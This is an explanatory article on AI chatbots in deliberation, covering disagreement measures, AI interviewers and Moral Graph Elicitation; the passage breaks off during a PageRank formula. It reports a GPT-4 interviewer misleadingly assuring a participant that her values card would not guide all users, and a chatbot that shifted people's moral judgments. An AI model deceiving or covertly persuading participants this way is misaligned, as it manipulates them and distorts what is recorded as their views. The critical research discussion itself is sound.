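# Using AI Chatbots to Elicit Values and Reduce Disagreement in Deliberation

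## Values, policy positions and ways of measuring disagreement

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons, and are willing to revise their views, before making a decision together. Since about 2023, researchers and civic groups have tried using AI chatbots for parts of this process. Some chatbots interview people individually about their political views and the values behind them. Others argue with people, or collect a group's opinions and write a statement that all its members might accept. Researchers and civic groups hope these conversations will bring out what people care about, and that people on opposite sides will disagree less or at least understand each other better. Whether that happens depends largely on what counts as disagreement.

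### Deliberation and its cost

Deliberation involves "weighing and reflecting on preferences, values, and interests" with other people, according to a standard academic definition quoted in the Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values*. Deliberation often comes before a vote, which only counts opinions as they stand.

One well-known formal method of deliberation is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin devised in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes how organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public and send its members balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again, and the organisers treat the change as an estimate of how public opinion would shift if people had the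 time and information. A citizens' assembly also brings together a cross-section of the public, chosen by lottery, but its members work towards a set of recommendations.

Both are expensive. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a price of £150,000 to £750,000 for an assembly of 50 to 250 people. If the lowest price is for the smallest assembly and the highest is for the largest, each costs about £3,000 per person. Fishkin describes the underlying problem as a trilemma. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) sets it out as a conflict between including everyone, giving everyone an equal say and having people think the issue through. A national vote includes everyone equally but doesn't require discussion, while a deliberative poll provides equality and discussion for only a few hundred people.

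Software had loosened this constraint before chatbots arrived. Thousands of people can take part on Polis, an online voting platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The program groups people who vote alike and identifies points of consensus and division. But Tessler and colleagues object that votes on separate statements carry little of the reasoning behind them, and a chatbot can at least ask for that reasoning. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) adds the economic argument that each extra participant requires computing time instead of staff time, and that the price of computing for a task of given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

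The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, which Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe as neural networks that learn from vast quantities of text to predict the next piece of text, and that developers then train further to hold a dialogue and follow certain rules. Whoever sets up a chatbot usually assigns its role in a system prompt, a written instruction that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The same model can work as an interviewer if it is instructed to ask one open question at a time and offer no opinions, or as an advocate if it is instructed to make the best case for a carbon tax, though a prompt does not guarantee that the model will stay in its role. Two experiments on "talking to a chatbot" may therefore have almost nothing in common except the software.

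### Positions, preferences and values

Suppose a town proposes a law to fine drivers who use residential streets as short cuts, and to put number-plate cameras on those streets to catch them. (The Alan Turing Institute discusses a policy much like this.) Two residents oppose the law. One works from home and does not want the council to keep a log of who drives where. The other drives to a night shift and thinks the fines will fall on people who cannot choose when or how they travel.

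The two residents have the same policy position, since both oppose the law. They may also have the same preferences, which are rankings of the options on offer. If the council suggested speed humps instead, both might accept them. But their values differ. A value is something a person treats as important in itself and uses to judge options. One resident is judging the law by privacy and the other by fairness. This difference starts to matter when the council amends the law. A promise to delete all records within an hour might win over the resident who works from home but would do nothing for the night worker. An exemption for shift workers might win over the night worker but would do nothing for the resident who works from home.

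*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but for different reasons. The Singaporean cared about whether information is accurate and can be verified, while the Chinese participant cared about public safety and social order.

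Recording people's preferences is a poor substitute for asking about their values. Yao and colleagues also examined an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which users had picked the chatbot reply they liked better and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that a preference can also rest on bad information, or on a person having grown used to narrow circumstances. And a ranking on its own doesn't include reasons that other people could respond to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of one person who defends free speech because it helps a society find the truth and another who would limit harmful speech for the sake of human dignity. They can argue with each other and perhaps refine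 their views, but once an analyst has reduced those views to rankings, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

Whether a person's values stay the same across situations is less settled. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten basic values underlies much survey research, holds that attitudes concern particular things, while values serve as standards across situations. On this account, which Schwartz (2022) summarises, each person has an ordered system of values, and one questionnaire should reveal much of it. Yao and colleagues tested this by having participants fill in Schwartz's questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions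 of law and rights, but far below it in questions about their own life choices. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since a language model translated the situational answers into Schwartz's categories. Even so, 53% is low enough that anyone who wants to know which values a person brings to a camera law should ask about that law specifically.

### Facts, values and party loyalty

People can also disagree about the camera law even if they share the same values. They may have different beliefs about whether cameras reduce traffic, or they may side with their party. A conversation can change one of these sources of disagreement without changing the others.

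Factual errors are the easiest to correct, but correcting them often achieves less than one would expect. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven survey experiments over 11 years that gave Americans accurate figures on the size of the immigrant population, which most people overestimate. Participants lowered their estimates, but their attitudes toward immigration barely changed. The researchers suspect that people's attitudes may lead to the inflated estimates rather than the reverse.

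Party loyalty can affect people's views of a policy more than its content does. In the four studies of *Party over policy* (2003), participants judged a welfare policy almost exclusively by the position their own party had supposedly taken, even when they were thinking hard about it, and then denied that the party had influenced them. The participants were small groups of students, and newer work is less bleak. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises two large experiments with American adults by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. Clear information about the policy weakened the influence of the party label, but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. The strength of the result varied by issue. The result is directly relevant to chatbots because some of them supply information and others only ask people to reflect.

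Feelings toward the other party are separate from values and policy positions. Enríquez and colleagues consider it a crucial finding that people support democratic norms more once they learn that their opponents are less hostile to those norms than they had thought, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reports experiments with 2,846 Americans in which changing participants' beliefs about the other party's make-up, policy views and support for undemocratic practices had no consistent effect on their animosity or their own support for such practices. Its review of 67 earlier statistical tests also found only weak evidence that corrections work.

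### Measuring disagreement

Researchers usually ask people to place themselves on a numbered scale before and after a conversation, often from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for).

The standard deviation measures how spread out people are. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the group's average. The average distance from the scale's midpoint, here 5, measures how extreme people are on either side. Researchers call both measures issue polarization, so readers cannot tell from the term alone what a study measured. The partisan gap is the difference between the average positions of two parties' supporters. The range within a group is its highest answer minus its lowest.

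Each of these measures describes the answers to one survey and does not follow individual people from the first survey to the second. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) does this with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of people. A pair counts +1 if the same person is higher on the scale in both surveys and −1 if the two have changed order, and tau is the average over all pairs. A tau of 1 means that everyone has kept their place in the order. The lower the tau, the more pairs have changed order, which the paper calls opinion mixing.

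An example with six people shows how the measures can give different results. Three belong to party A and hold positions 1, 2 and 3, and three belong to party B and hold positions 7, 8 and 9.

| What happens | Party A | Party B | Standard deviation | Average distance from 5 | Partisan gap | Range within each party | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 3.11 | 3 | 6 | 2 | – |
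| Everyone moves up one point | 2, 3, 4 | 8, 9, 10 | 3.11 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone moves one point toward 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 2.16 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Each party agrees within itself | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 3.0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 on average, with ties broken at random |
| The people at 3 and 7 trade places | 1, 2, 7 | 3, 8, 9 | 3.11 | 3 | 3.33 | 6 | 0.87 |

(The deviations here divide by the number of people. Goyal and colleagues divide by one less, as is usual for samples, which would make the starting figure 3.41.)

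When everyone moves up a point, all six people change their minds and the average rises from 5 to 6, but no measure of disagreement changes. When everyone moves toward 5, the deviation and the partisan gap both fall. When each party comes to agree within itself, the deviation drops from 3.11 to 3.0. A study could report this as a small reduction in disagreement, even though the parties are as far apart as before and have lost their internal dissent. When two people cross over, the partisan gap nearly halves but the deviation stays the same.

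The standard deviation also doesn't capture the shape of the distribution of opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, separates dispersion, how widely opinions spread, from bimodality, whether they form two clusters. If eleven people each hold a different whole-number position from 0 to 10, their standard deviation is 3.16, slightly more than that of the two opposed camps in the table, even though their opinions are evenly spread.

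Affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, needs its own survey question. A common measure subtracts how warmly each person feels toward the other side from how warmly they feel toward their own, then averages the results. Someone who rates their own party 80 out of 100 and the other 20 scores 60, regardless of what either party thinks about cameras. Willingness to accept a decision one opposes is separate from both affective polarization and policy positions. Enríquez and colleagues report that people accept unwelcome outcomes more readily when they believe the process was fair, and this can happen even if no one's position on the scale changes.

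Any of these figures needs a comparison group, because people's answers change when they take the same survey twice. In a 2022 deliberative poll on virtual reality that Goyal and colleagues analysed, 6,101 people took both surveys and did nothing in between. On the typical question, the variance of their answers (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 6.8%. Without such a group, researchers could easily mistake a drop of that size for an effect of the chatbot.

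### When less disagreement is not an improvement

Disagreement can narrow because people have reconsidered or because they felt pressure to conform, and both can produce identical distributions. Goyal and colleagues argue that mixing helps to distinguish the two, since people who merely drift toward the average keep their order, as in the third row of the table. In the 2022 poll, the median tau was 0.25 among those who deliberated and 0.30 in the comparison group, so discussion reordered people somewhat more than a repeated survey did. This is only suggestive, because careless answers also change the order, and people can change their minds under pressure as well as through argument.

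People can also agree on a statement because it is vague. Both opponents of the camera law and most of its supporters could sign a statement that the council should balance traffic control with residents' rights, but it would settle nothing about the cameras. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built a system that writes group statements, warn that an AI that seeks the widest endorsement in a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

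Minority views can also go missing. Enríquez and colleagues note that summaries by language models often underrepresent them. The same can happen in survey data. If the people at 1 and 9 in the example drop out before the second survey, the deviation falls from 3.11 to 2.55 and the partisan gap from 6 to 5, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Theorists of deliberation have adjusted their standard accordingly. Earlier theorists held that good deliberation aims at consensus, while the revised list that the Alan Turing Institute reproduces includes both consensus and clarifying conflict as aims. The two residents who oppose the cameras might begin as allies, then discover while talking that one objects to the records and the other to the fines, and end up on opposite sides of an amended law. Every measure of distance between them would go up, but they would now know what they disagree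 about.

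## How an AI interviewer draws out views and reasons

You can't tell from a score of 2 out of 10 on the camera law whether a resident objects to the records or to the fines. To find out, someone has to ask the resident and follow up on the answers. Skilled human interviewers do this well but are expensive, so researchers have usually had to choose between long conversations with a few people and a questionnaire for thousands. An AI interviewer is a chatbot that asks questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers without arguing for a view. It could let researchers have long conversations with thousands of people.

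### From topic guide to transcript

For *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) interviewed Germans about migration policy and published the full instructions they gave their chatbot, so readers can follow the procedure from start to finish.

An AI interviewer starts with a topic guide, a short list of subjects to cover in every conversation. One guide began with immigration in general, then moved to events or experiences that had shaped the person's view, what a typical recent immigrant is like, how the political parties had handled the issue, and which measures the person would adopt.

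The researchers put the guide and a description of the interviewer's role into a system prompt. The chatbot had to cover every question in the guide, but when the person brought something up, it was to pursue that before returning to the guide. In some interviews the prompt also contained detailed rules of conduct, which allowed the chatbot to say "I understand" but not "That is an important thought", because praise suggests which answers are welcome.

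The chatbot introduced itself as an AI, promised not to judge, and asked what the person thought about immigration and migration policy in Germany. A question this broad lets people decide what to mention first. After each answer, the chatbot had to decide whether to probe further or move on. The longer prompt gave it four things to check: whether the person had fully answered, whether anything needed clarifying, whether a deeper question would produce something valuable, and whether it had already asked too many follow-ups on the subject. To probe, it could ask for an example from daily life, or ask what an ambiguous word meant, how the person had experienced an event, or why they thought something had happened.

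The longer prompt also limited the interview to ten minutes. At the end, the chatbot asked whether anything important was missing, then sent the person to an ordinary questionnaire. The software saved a transcript.

How well a chatbot follows such a prompt depends on the model behind it. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the fieldwork, and the team tried it with the prompt they had developed for GPT-4o, an older model. GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o for the written interviews. A newer model may not interview better, so anyone who changes the model needs to retest the prompt.

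### What a follow-up can reach

Suppose a chatbot asks a home carer what she thinks of the camera law, and she says it would be a nightmare for people like her. On a questionnaire, she would probably tick "strongly oppose" and, if it listed reasons, "inconvenience to drivers". The chatbot instead asks her what would make it a nightmare. She explains that she visits six or seven patients a day on those streets, and that anyone who saw the log could work out who is ill. The fines hardly bother her, since her employer would pay them. Her objection is about her patients' privacy, which was not on the questionnaire's list of reasons.

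A rule-based chatbot, which follows a script, could have asked "Why do you say that?" and might have got the same answer. But it would also ask that of someone who had already explained their reasons. A language model bases its next question on what the person has just said, so it could go on to ask the carer who she thinks would look at the log.

*Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?* (Cuevas, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this flexibility adds. The participants, 399 employees of a large US technology company, discussed which values matter most in the design of AI systems. Everyone answered three main questions with two follow-ups each. The researchers wrote the follow-ups for one group in advance, and GPT-3.5 generated them for the other two. Before it wrote a question, the model had to note the person's opinion, the reason for it and what they had left unanswered. One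 of these two groups also received a summary of the conversation to confirm or dispute.

The generated follow-ups did not get people to write more. Participants averaged 258 words with the scripted chatbot, and 255 and 242 with the two versions that used a language model. Their vocabulary was somewhat more varied with the language model, but this is a crude measure of how rich their answers were. Satisfaction differed more clearly. It was 5.2 on an 11-point scale with the scripted chatbot, 6.7 with the language model, and 7.1 in the group that also received a summary. Of the 122 people in that group, 115 agreed with the summary, though people may accept a summary that leaves something out. On average, participants would still have slightly preferred a human interviewer.

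GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Later evidence on follow-ups is mixed too. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review by Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), covers two studies in which AI-generated follow-ups appeared to make answers deeper, and another in which GPT-4 drew out less detail than follow-ups written beforehand. Most of the reviewers work for a vendor of AI interviewers, so they had little reason to play down the technology. A good script may be enough for a narrow topic with predictable answers, but nobody drafting a script about traffic would have thought of the carer's patients.

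### What the German interviews added

In autumn 2025, Wuttke and colleagues recruited participants from two online survey panels and assigned 1,039 of them to an interview. Afterwards, the participants answered all the migration questions from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a large academic survey. The final analysis included 571 people. A language model divided their transcripts into 16,034 short units, about 27 per interview, and labelled each by topic and type of argument. Trained researchers checked the results.

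On the survey's scale from 1 (make immigration easier) to 11 (restrict it), supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and those of the pro-business FDP about 6.5, which is fairly close. But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and only 9% for FDP supporters, who typically began with the labour market. Humanitarian concerns made up 12% for supporters of the left-wing Die Linke and 1% for supporters of the far-right AfD.

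Wuttke and colleagues conclude that people with similar scores can think about an issue in very different ways. The idea is plausible, but these figures are weak support for it because they are averages for parties more than a point apart, rather than results for individuals with the same score. The researchers also call the contrasts exploratory. The topic guide affects what comes up too. Participants talked about government failure more often than about threats to German culture, which has its own question in the standard survey. But the guide included a request to assess the parties' record, which invites complaints about government. Answers to the opening question are better evidence of what was already on people's minds.

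Many people will respond with another assertion when a chatbot asks them why they hold a view. In the interviews, about half of the units in every party's group were plain claims or judgements. Anecdotes accounted for roughly a tenth and statistics for less than 2%. Causal explanations ranged from 12% among AfD supporters to 21% among supporters of Die Linke.

Participants generally liked the interviewer. They rated it above the midpoint for being polite, clear, impartial, motivating and compassionate, though compassion scored lowest. Fewer than 1% reported an offensive or inappropriate remark. A large majority said the conversation had captured their individual views better than the survey did, but many wanted an ordinary survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers.

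### Speaking, typing and dropping out

The researchers assigned some participants to speak with the interviewer and some to type, and let the rest choose. Of the 346 people with a choice, 249 chose typing. Dropout was highest among those who were assigned to speak. 56% of people who spoke reported no trouble giving their answers, compared with 79% of those who typed.

But those who completed a voice interview said much more, averaging 609 words against 300 for typed interviews, and took less time. Typing was more tiring, and answers became shorter after about the tenth turn. People who chose voice strongly preferred the interview to the survey. The two versions used different models and interfaces, so speech itself may not explain all of these differences. Letting people choose between voice and typing still looks sensible, but anyone comparing the transcripts has to allow for spoken answers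 being longer and more conversational.

The favourable ratings come only from people who finished. The researchers left out about a quarter of those assigned to an interview because they couldn't match transcripts to surveys, a fault that better software would fix, and other people gave up. The participants all belonged to online panels and were used to answering surveys on a screen, so dropout could be worse among the general public. If people who write slowly or struggle with the technology leave more often, their reasons will be missing from the transcripts.

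Speaking helps people who dislike writing, but speech recognition introduces errors. Tirumala and colleagues report that the best systems get about 5% of English words wrong, and about 11% when transcribing live. Strong accents may make this worse. Researchers can transcribe a recording again later, but by then the chatbot has already chosen its questions from the live transcript. Many voice systems also turn speech into text before the language model receives it, which removes the tone of voice. The reviewers recommend such interviewers for studies where follow-up questions are not pivotal and emotion is not central, but interviews about people's values will often meet neither condition.

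### Fear of judgment and suspicion of bias

People may be more open with a machine than with a person. Tirumala and colleagues cite years of research suggesting that respondents are more open about sensitive subjects in automated surveys. In the 2023 experiment, participants said they liked that the conversation felt anonymous and free of judgment. This advantage may shrink as chatbots become more humanlike. In one study from the review, a more conversational chatbot led people to disclose more about themselves, but also to give slightly more answers meant to make them look good.

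People also have to believe that the chatbot isn't biased against their views. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 331 Germans in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. It used a chatbot version of a voting advice application, a tool that compares a user's opinions with party platforms. Users could first ask the chatbot anything about the election. It then gave them up to ten policy statements, one at a time, and explained how their response to each matched the positions of the parties they were considering. Because it also supplied information, the chatbot was not purely an interviewer.

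The researchers later interviewed ten of the users by phone, and several said the chatbot had made them think. One said that, unlike with the usual clicking of buttons, "you had to think: okay, why am I actually for or against it?" Another said it had not changed their opinion but had helped them sort out the parties. Some users complained that it repeated their own opinions back to them, while others praised its counterarguments. These interviews cannot establish that the chatbot increased reflection, because they rely on ten users' recollections and there was no comparison group. Only 39% of users responded to all ten statements.

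About 11% of users thought the chatbot presented some parties more favourably than others. People placed themselves on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, and each point further right multiplied the odds of a higher bias rating by 1.32. If that ratio holds along the whole scale, someone at 8 has about five times the odds of someone at 2. The sample leaned left, averaging 3.8, so a more representative group might have included more people who perceived bias.

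Right-leaning users may have noticed a real slant in the chatbot, or they may have expected one. Earlier tests had found that language models lean left, and Zhu and colleagues had trouble getting them to produce consistently conservative arguments. A slant, whether real or expected, would be a problem for an AI interviewer. If people on the right suspect the chatbot and hold back while people on the left speak freely, the transcripts will misrepresent what the two sides disagree about.

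### Asking about values before options

An interview that opens with "What do you think of the camera law?" narrows the conversation to one option. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people usually list alternatives first and only then ask what they want from them. He considers this order backward, and in value-focused thinking people first ask what they want and then list alternatives.

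In the town, the interviewer would begin by asking residents what they want from their streets. One might say "more enforcement", which is a means to something else. The interviewer would ask why that matters, and the resident might say that children should be able to cross the road safely. The resident cares about that in itself, and speed humps or a closed road might achieve it as well as cameras would. The carer could say at this stage that nobody should be able to trace her patients. The interviewer would bring up cameras, humps and closures only after this, and ask how well each serves what the resident has described.

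Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) describe decades of research in which decision makers left out much of what was relevant to a complex choice. A chatbot could suggest considerations that people have forgotten. But according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, AI-generated lists of objectives were incomplete and repetitive, and they mixed means with ends even when researchers had told the models not to. Keeney judged two of the lists better than most individuals could write, though not good enough for a proper decision analysis. Suggestions can also prompt people to express views that aren't their own, so an interviewer should wait to offer them until people have run out of their own ideas.

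Chatbots built to draw out people's values are still at an early stage. *Conversational Agents for Value Reflection* (Grauwde, Neerincx and Kudina, 2024) describes a planned comparison of a paper exercise, a scripted chatbot and a language model, all meant to help people reflect on the values at stake in public safety technology such as camera surveillance. The researchers expected the language model to produce the richest reflection, but the paper reports no results. Grauwde later collected conversations in which a language model prompted people to think about their values in public safety decisions. Two readers went through 20 of these conversations for *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026) and found eight values, including privacy, safety, fairness and trust. So people do name values when a chatbot asks about them,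 but it is not yet known whether they name more values, or different ones, than in an interview that starts with the policy. Some designs also turn each value into a short written card.

The interviewer's style can also make people sound more alike than they are. In an experiment with 128 people, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot that adapted to each user's way of thinking with a simpler one. People's reflections were more personal with the adaptive chatbot. The simpler chatbot produced similar profiles across participants, dominated by the language of thinking and reasoning. A town that used the simpler chatbot might conclude that its residents share an outlook when the similarity came from the chatbot.

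### Leading questions and comparable answers

Neutral wording is harder to maintain in a conversation than on a form, because nobody can check the questions in advance. The longer German prompt warned the chatbot against asking about a law on skilled immigration while adding that it is important for the economy. A subtler slip would have been to ask the carer whether she was worried about the fines. She might well have said yes, and the transcript would then contain a reason that came mostly from the chatbot. Human interviewers make this mistake too, but their habits differ. When a single model conducts every interview, the same slip can recur in thousands of transcripts, and the answers it produces can look like public opinion.

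Even neutral interviews are hard to compare, because each person answers different questions. If another resident never mentions patients, he may not care about their privacy, or he may not have thought of it. Likewise, the 1% figure for AfD supporters measures how often they brought up humanitarian concerns, and they might have responded differently to a direct question.

Wuttke and colleagues therefore recommend using interviews alongside surveys. They suggest, among other things, conducting the interviews first and basing the questionnaire on what comes up. The town could interview a few hundred residents, learn about the carer's patients, and then ask everyone how much that risk matters to them. It would be safer to ask only people who had not been interviewed. In the German study, everyone took the survey after the interview, so their answers may already have reflected ten minutes of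 talking about migration.

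## Moral Graph Elicitation: from interviews to a shared map of values

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for collecting people's judgments about how values relate, such as how the carer's worry about her patients relates to the home worker's wish to be left alone, and whether either resident might come to see the other's concern as the deeper one. A follow-up questionnaire could show how many residents share the carer's worry, but not how the two concerns relate. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews each person and records one of their values on a short card. Participants then judge whether moving from one card to another would make someone wiser, and their answers link the cards into a network called a moral graph.

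Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed the method as a way to decide how ChatGPT should answer contentious questions, not to settle public policy. OpenAI funded the work, which was part of Democratic Fine-Tuning, a larger project at a research group called the Meaning Alignment Institute. The project's goal was to train a language model on the finished graph, but the paper covers only the steps up to the graph. It describes those steps in unusual detail, so readers can see where each judgment comes from and what gets lost in the process.

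### What a person attends to

The method needs a definition of a value that is concrete enough to write on a card. Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". In their example of choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether the restaurant is open is a merely instrumental criterion, but whether it allows the intimacy you want in a friendship is not.

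They then ask what a person pays attention to when choosing. They call each of these things an attentional policy, and they call the policy constitutive if the person considers paying attention to that thing part of living well. Their final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

By this definition, one word can cover several values. Someone who cares about honesty may attend to the limits of their evidence, to phrasings the listener could misread, or to whether their words feel true to themselves. The researchers give each of these its own card. In the town, the home worker and the carer would both say they care about privacy, but he attends to whether anyone is keeping track of him, while she attends to what her patients have entrusted to her and who would be exposed if the records got out.

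The definition also excludes policy positions, slogans and the goals of a political group, although a value may lie behind them. If someone offers one of these, the chatbot is supposed to keep asking questions until it finds what the person was paying attention to.

### From "murder" to a values card

In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks which weapons the rioters of January 6 used at the US Capitol. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a chatbot running on GPT-4 continued the interview from there.

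The chatbot had four strategies for getting from an opinion to a value. It usually began by asking what the person paid attention to when making similar choices. If they replied with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask for a time when they had lived by the value. If they couldn't think of one, it could ask what someone they admired would pay attention to.

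Klingefjord and colleagues say the method works even for people who start from a slogan like "Abortion is murder", and they print one such conversation in full. The participant advised the girl not to have an abortion, saying that life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul and the girl would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience of deciding by these values, the participant quoted the commandment against killing. The chatbot then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She said she had once thought she was pregnant in college, when she was already a Christian, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself.

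The chatbot asked what she attends to when she looks back on that time. She talked about how her faith had matured, how scared she had been, how others would feel and how she had not fully considered the outcome. She added that she turns to the Bible when in doubt.

The chatbot then showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card listed four things to attend to: situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions in line with the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

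She agreed with the card as long as the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, because the exercise was meant to pool the cards into guidance for one model. She refused again, the chatbot rephrased its question, and she finally answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. Participants could normally edit a card until they were satisfied, but the transcript shows no new version that includes her condition.

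Lazar and Manuali object that turning whole conversations into a few characteristic values is "very lossy compression", and this conversation supports their objection. The card leaves out her fear, her concern for others and her belief about the baby's soul, and it includes loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned. Some compression is unavoidable, since nobody can compare 500 transcripts. But the card also omits her claim that abortion is murder and her refusal to support other religions, the two things most likely to put her at odds with other participants.

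Her eventual approval is not strong evidence that the card was accurate. Lazar and Manuali criticise such projects for relying on participants to approve summaries afterwards instead of measuring how faithful the summaries are. *Full-Stack Alignment*, whose core contributors include all three creators of the method, warns that after a long dialogue it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from what a model suggested and they accepted. The warning is about values recorded as free text, but it also applies to a card that a model has written after a long interview.

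### Merging duplicate cards

If 500 people each produced a card, most pairs would never get compared, so the software merges cards that express the same value. For each new card, it ignores the title and converts the list of things to attend to into an embedding, a sequence of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then checks whether any of the nearest existing cards expresses the same value.

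Two cards count as the same if people instructed to follow either one would attend to exactly the same things, and if each card's author would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. The cards must also be about equally detailed, and both authors would have to see any remaining difference as an oversight.

This happens before the participant sees anything. If the model finds a match, the chatbot shows the existing card and asks how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool. The woman's card may therefore have been written for somebody else, which would explain the loyalty and blessing. When the researchers checked afterwards, 95% of participants felt their merged card represented them well.

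The trial ended with 85 cards, or nearly six participants per card. Whether that is the right number depends on which cards the language model treated as the same. If it had merged the carer's card with the home worker's because both concern records and privacy, the graph could not show that a promise to delete the records within an hour might satisfy one of them but not the other.

### Stories about becoming wiser

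Participants next judge which values are wiser than others. A value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. People find these comparisons hard to make in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who has moved from the old value to the new one.

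GPT-4 first groups cards that could be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it works out what both values are really about, what the person has understood about the first value, and how each item on the old card changes. It then turns these notes into a first-person story.

One pair from the parenting question was "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to believe discipline was the key to success, but sticking to routines left them exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual talk with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy, unforced reading. The narrator concludes that curiosity makes growth more enjoyable and lasting.

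The software picked three stories similar to each participant's own value. The participant read each story and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the narrator had become wiser. Participants agreed that curiosity was wiser than discipline when motivation is the issue. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving between those two is a change of focus and neither value serves the other's purpose.

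A link entered the graph if a majority agreed on it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the same trial, describes a stricter rule, under which the software also threw out a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the answers were too scattered. Under either rule, few people voted on each link. With 500 participants and three stories each, there were about 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per link on average for a graph of 100 links.

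The stories are the weakest step in the method. GPT-4 writes each one to present the move as a gain in wisdom, and participants then say they see it that way. It would be easy to write a story in the other direction, in which the narrator switches between hobbies for years, then takes up the violin, practises every morning and finds that routine is satisfying in a way curiosity never was. The link would be much more convincing if half the participants had read that version and still preferred curiosity, but the researchers report no such test.

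They acknowledge that the stories could carry the model's biases and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts from participants' interviews instead. There is some reason for concern, since in the 53-person experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments apparently did so.

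### The graph and the indirect vote

Formally, a moral graph is a collection of five things, written G = (S, C, U, V, E).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from the town |
|---|---|---|
| S | Scenarios in which it is unclear how to respond | A resident asks whether the council should install the cameras |
| C | Moral contexts, short descriptions of what is at stake | "When keeping records about people" |
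| U | Users, the people who take part | The residents |
| V | Values, as cards with duplicates merged | The carer's card about her patients |
| E | Edges, each a user's judgment that one value is wiser than another in a context | The home worker judges the carer's value wiser than his own |

Moral Graph Elicitation starts with scenarios and users and produces contexts, values, and links. A language model generates the contexts from the scenarios. The links in the published graph are the judgments that enough participants shared.

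To find the winning values in each context, the researchers use PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. In a moral graph, the links run from the less wise value to the wiser one. In a simple version of the calculation, every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the links leading out of it:

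score of a value = 1 + 0.85 × the sum, over all values that link to it, of (that value's score ÷ the number of links leading out of it)

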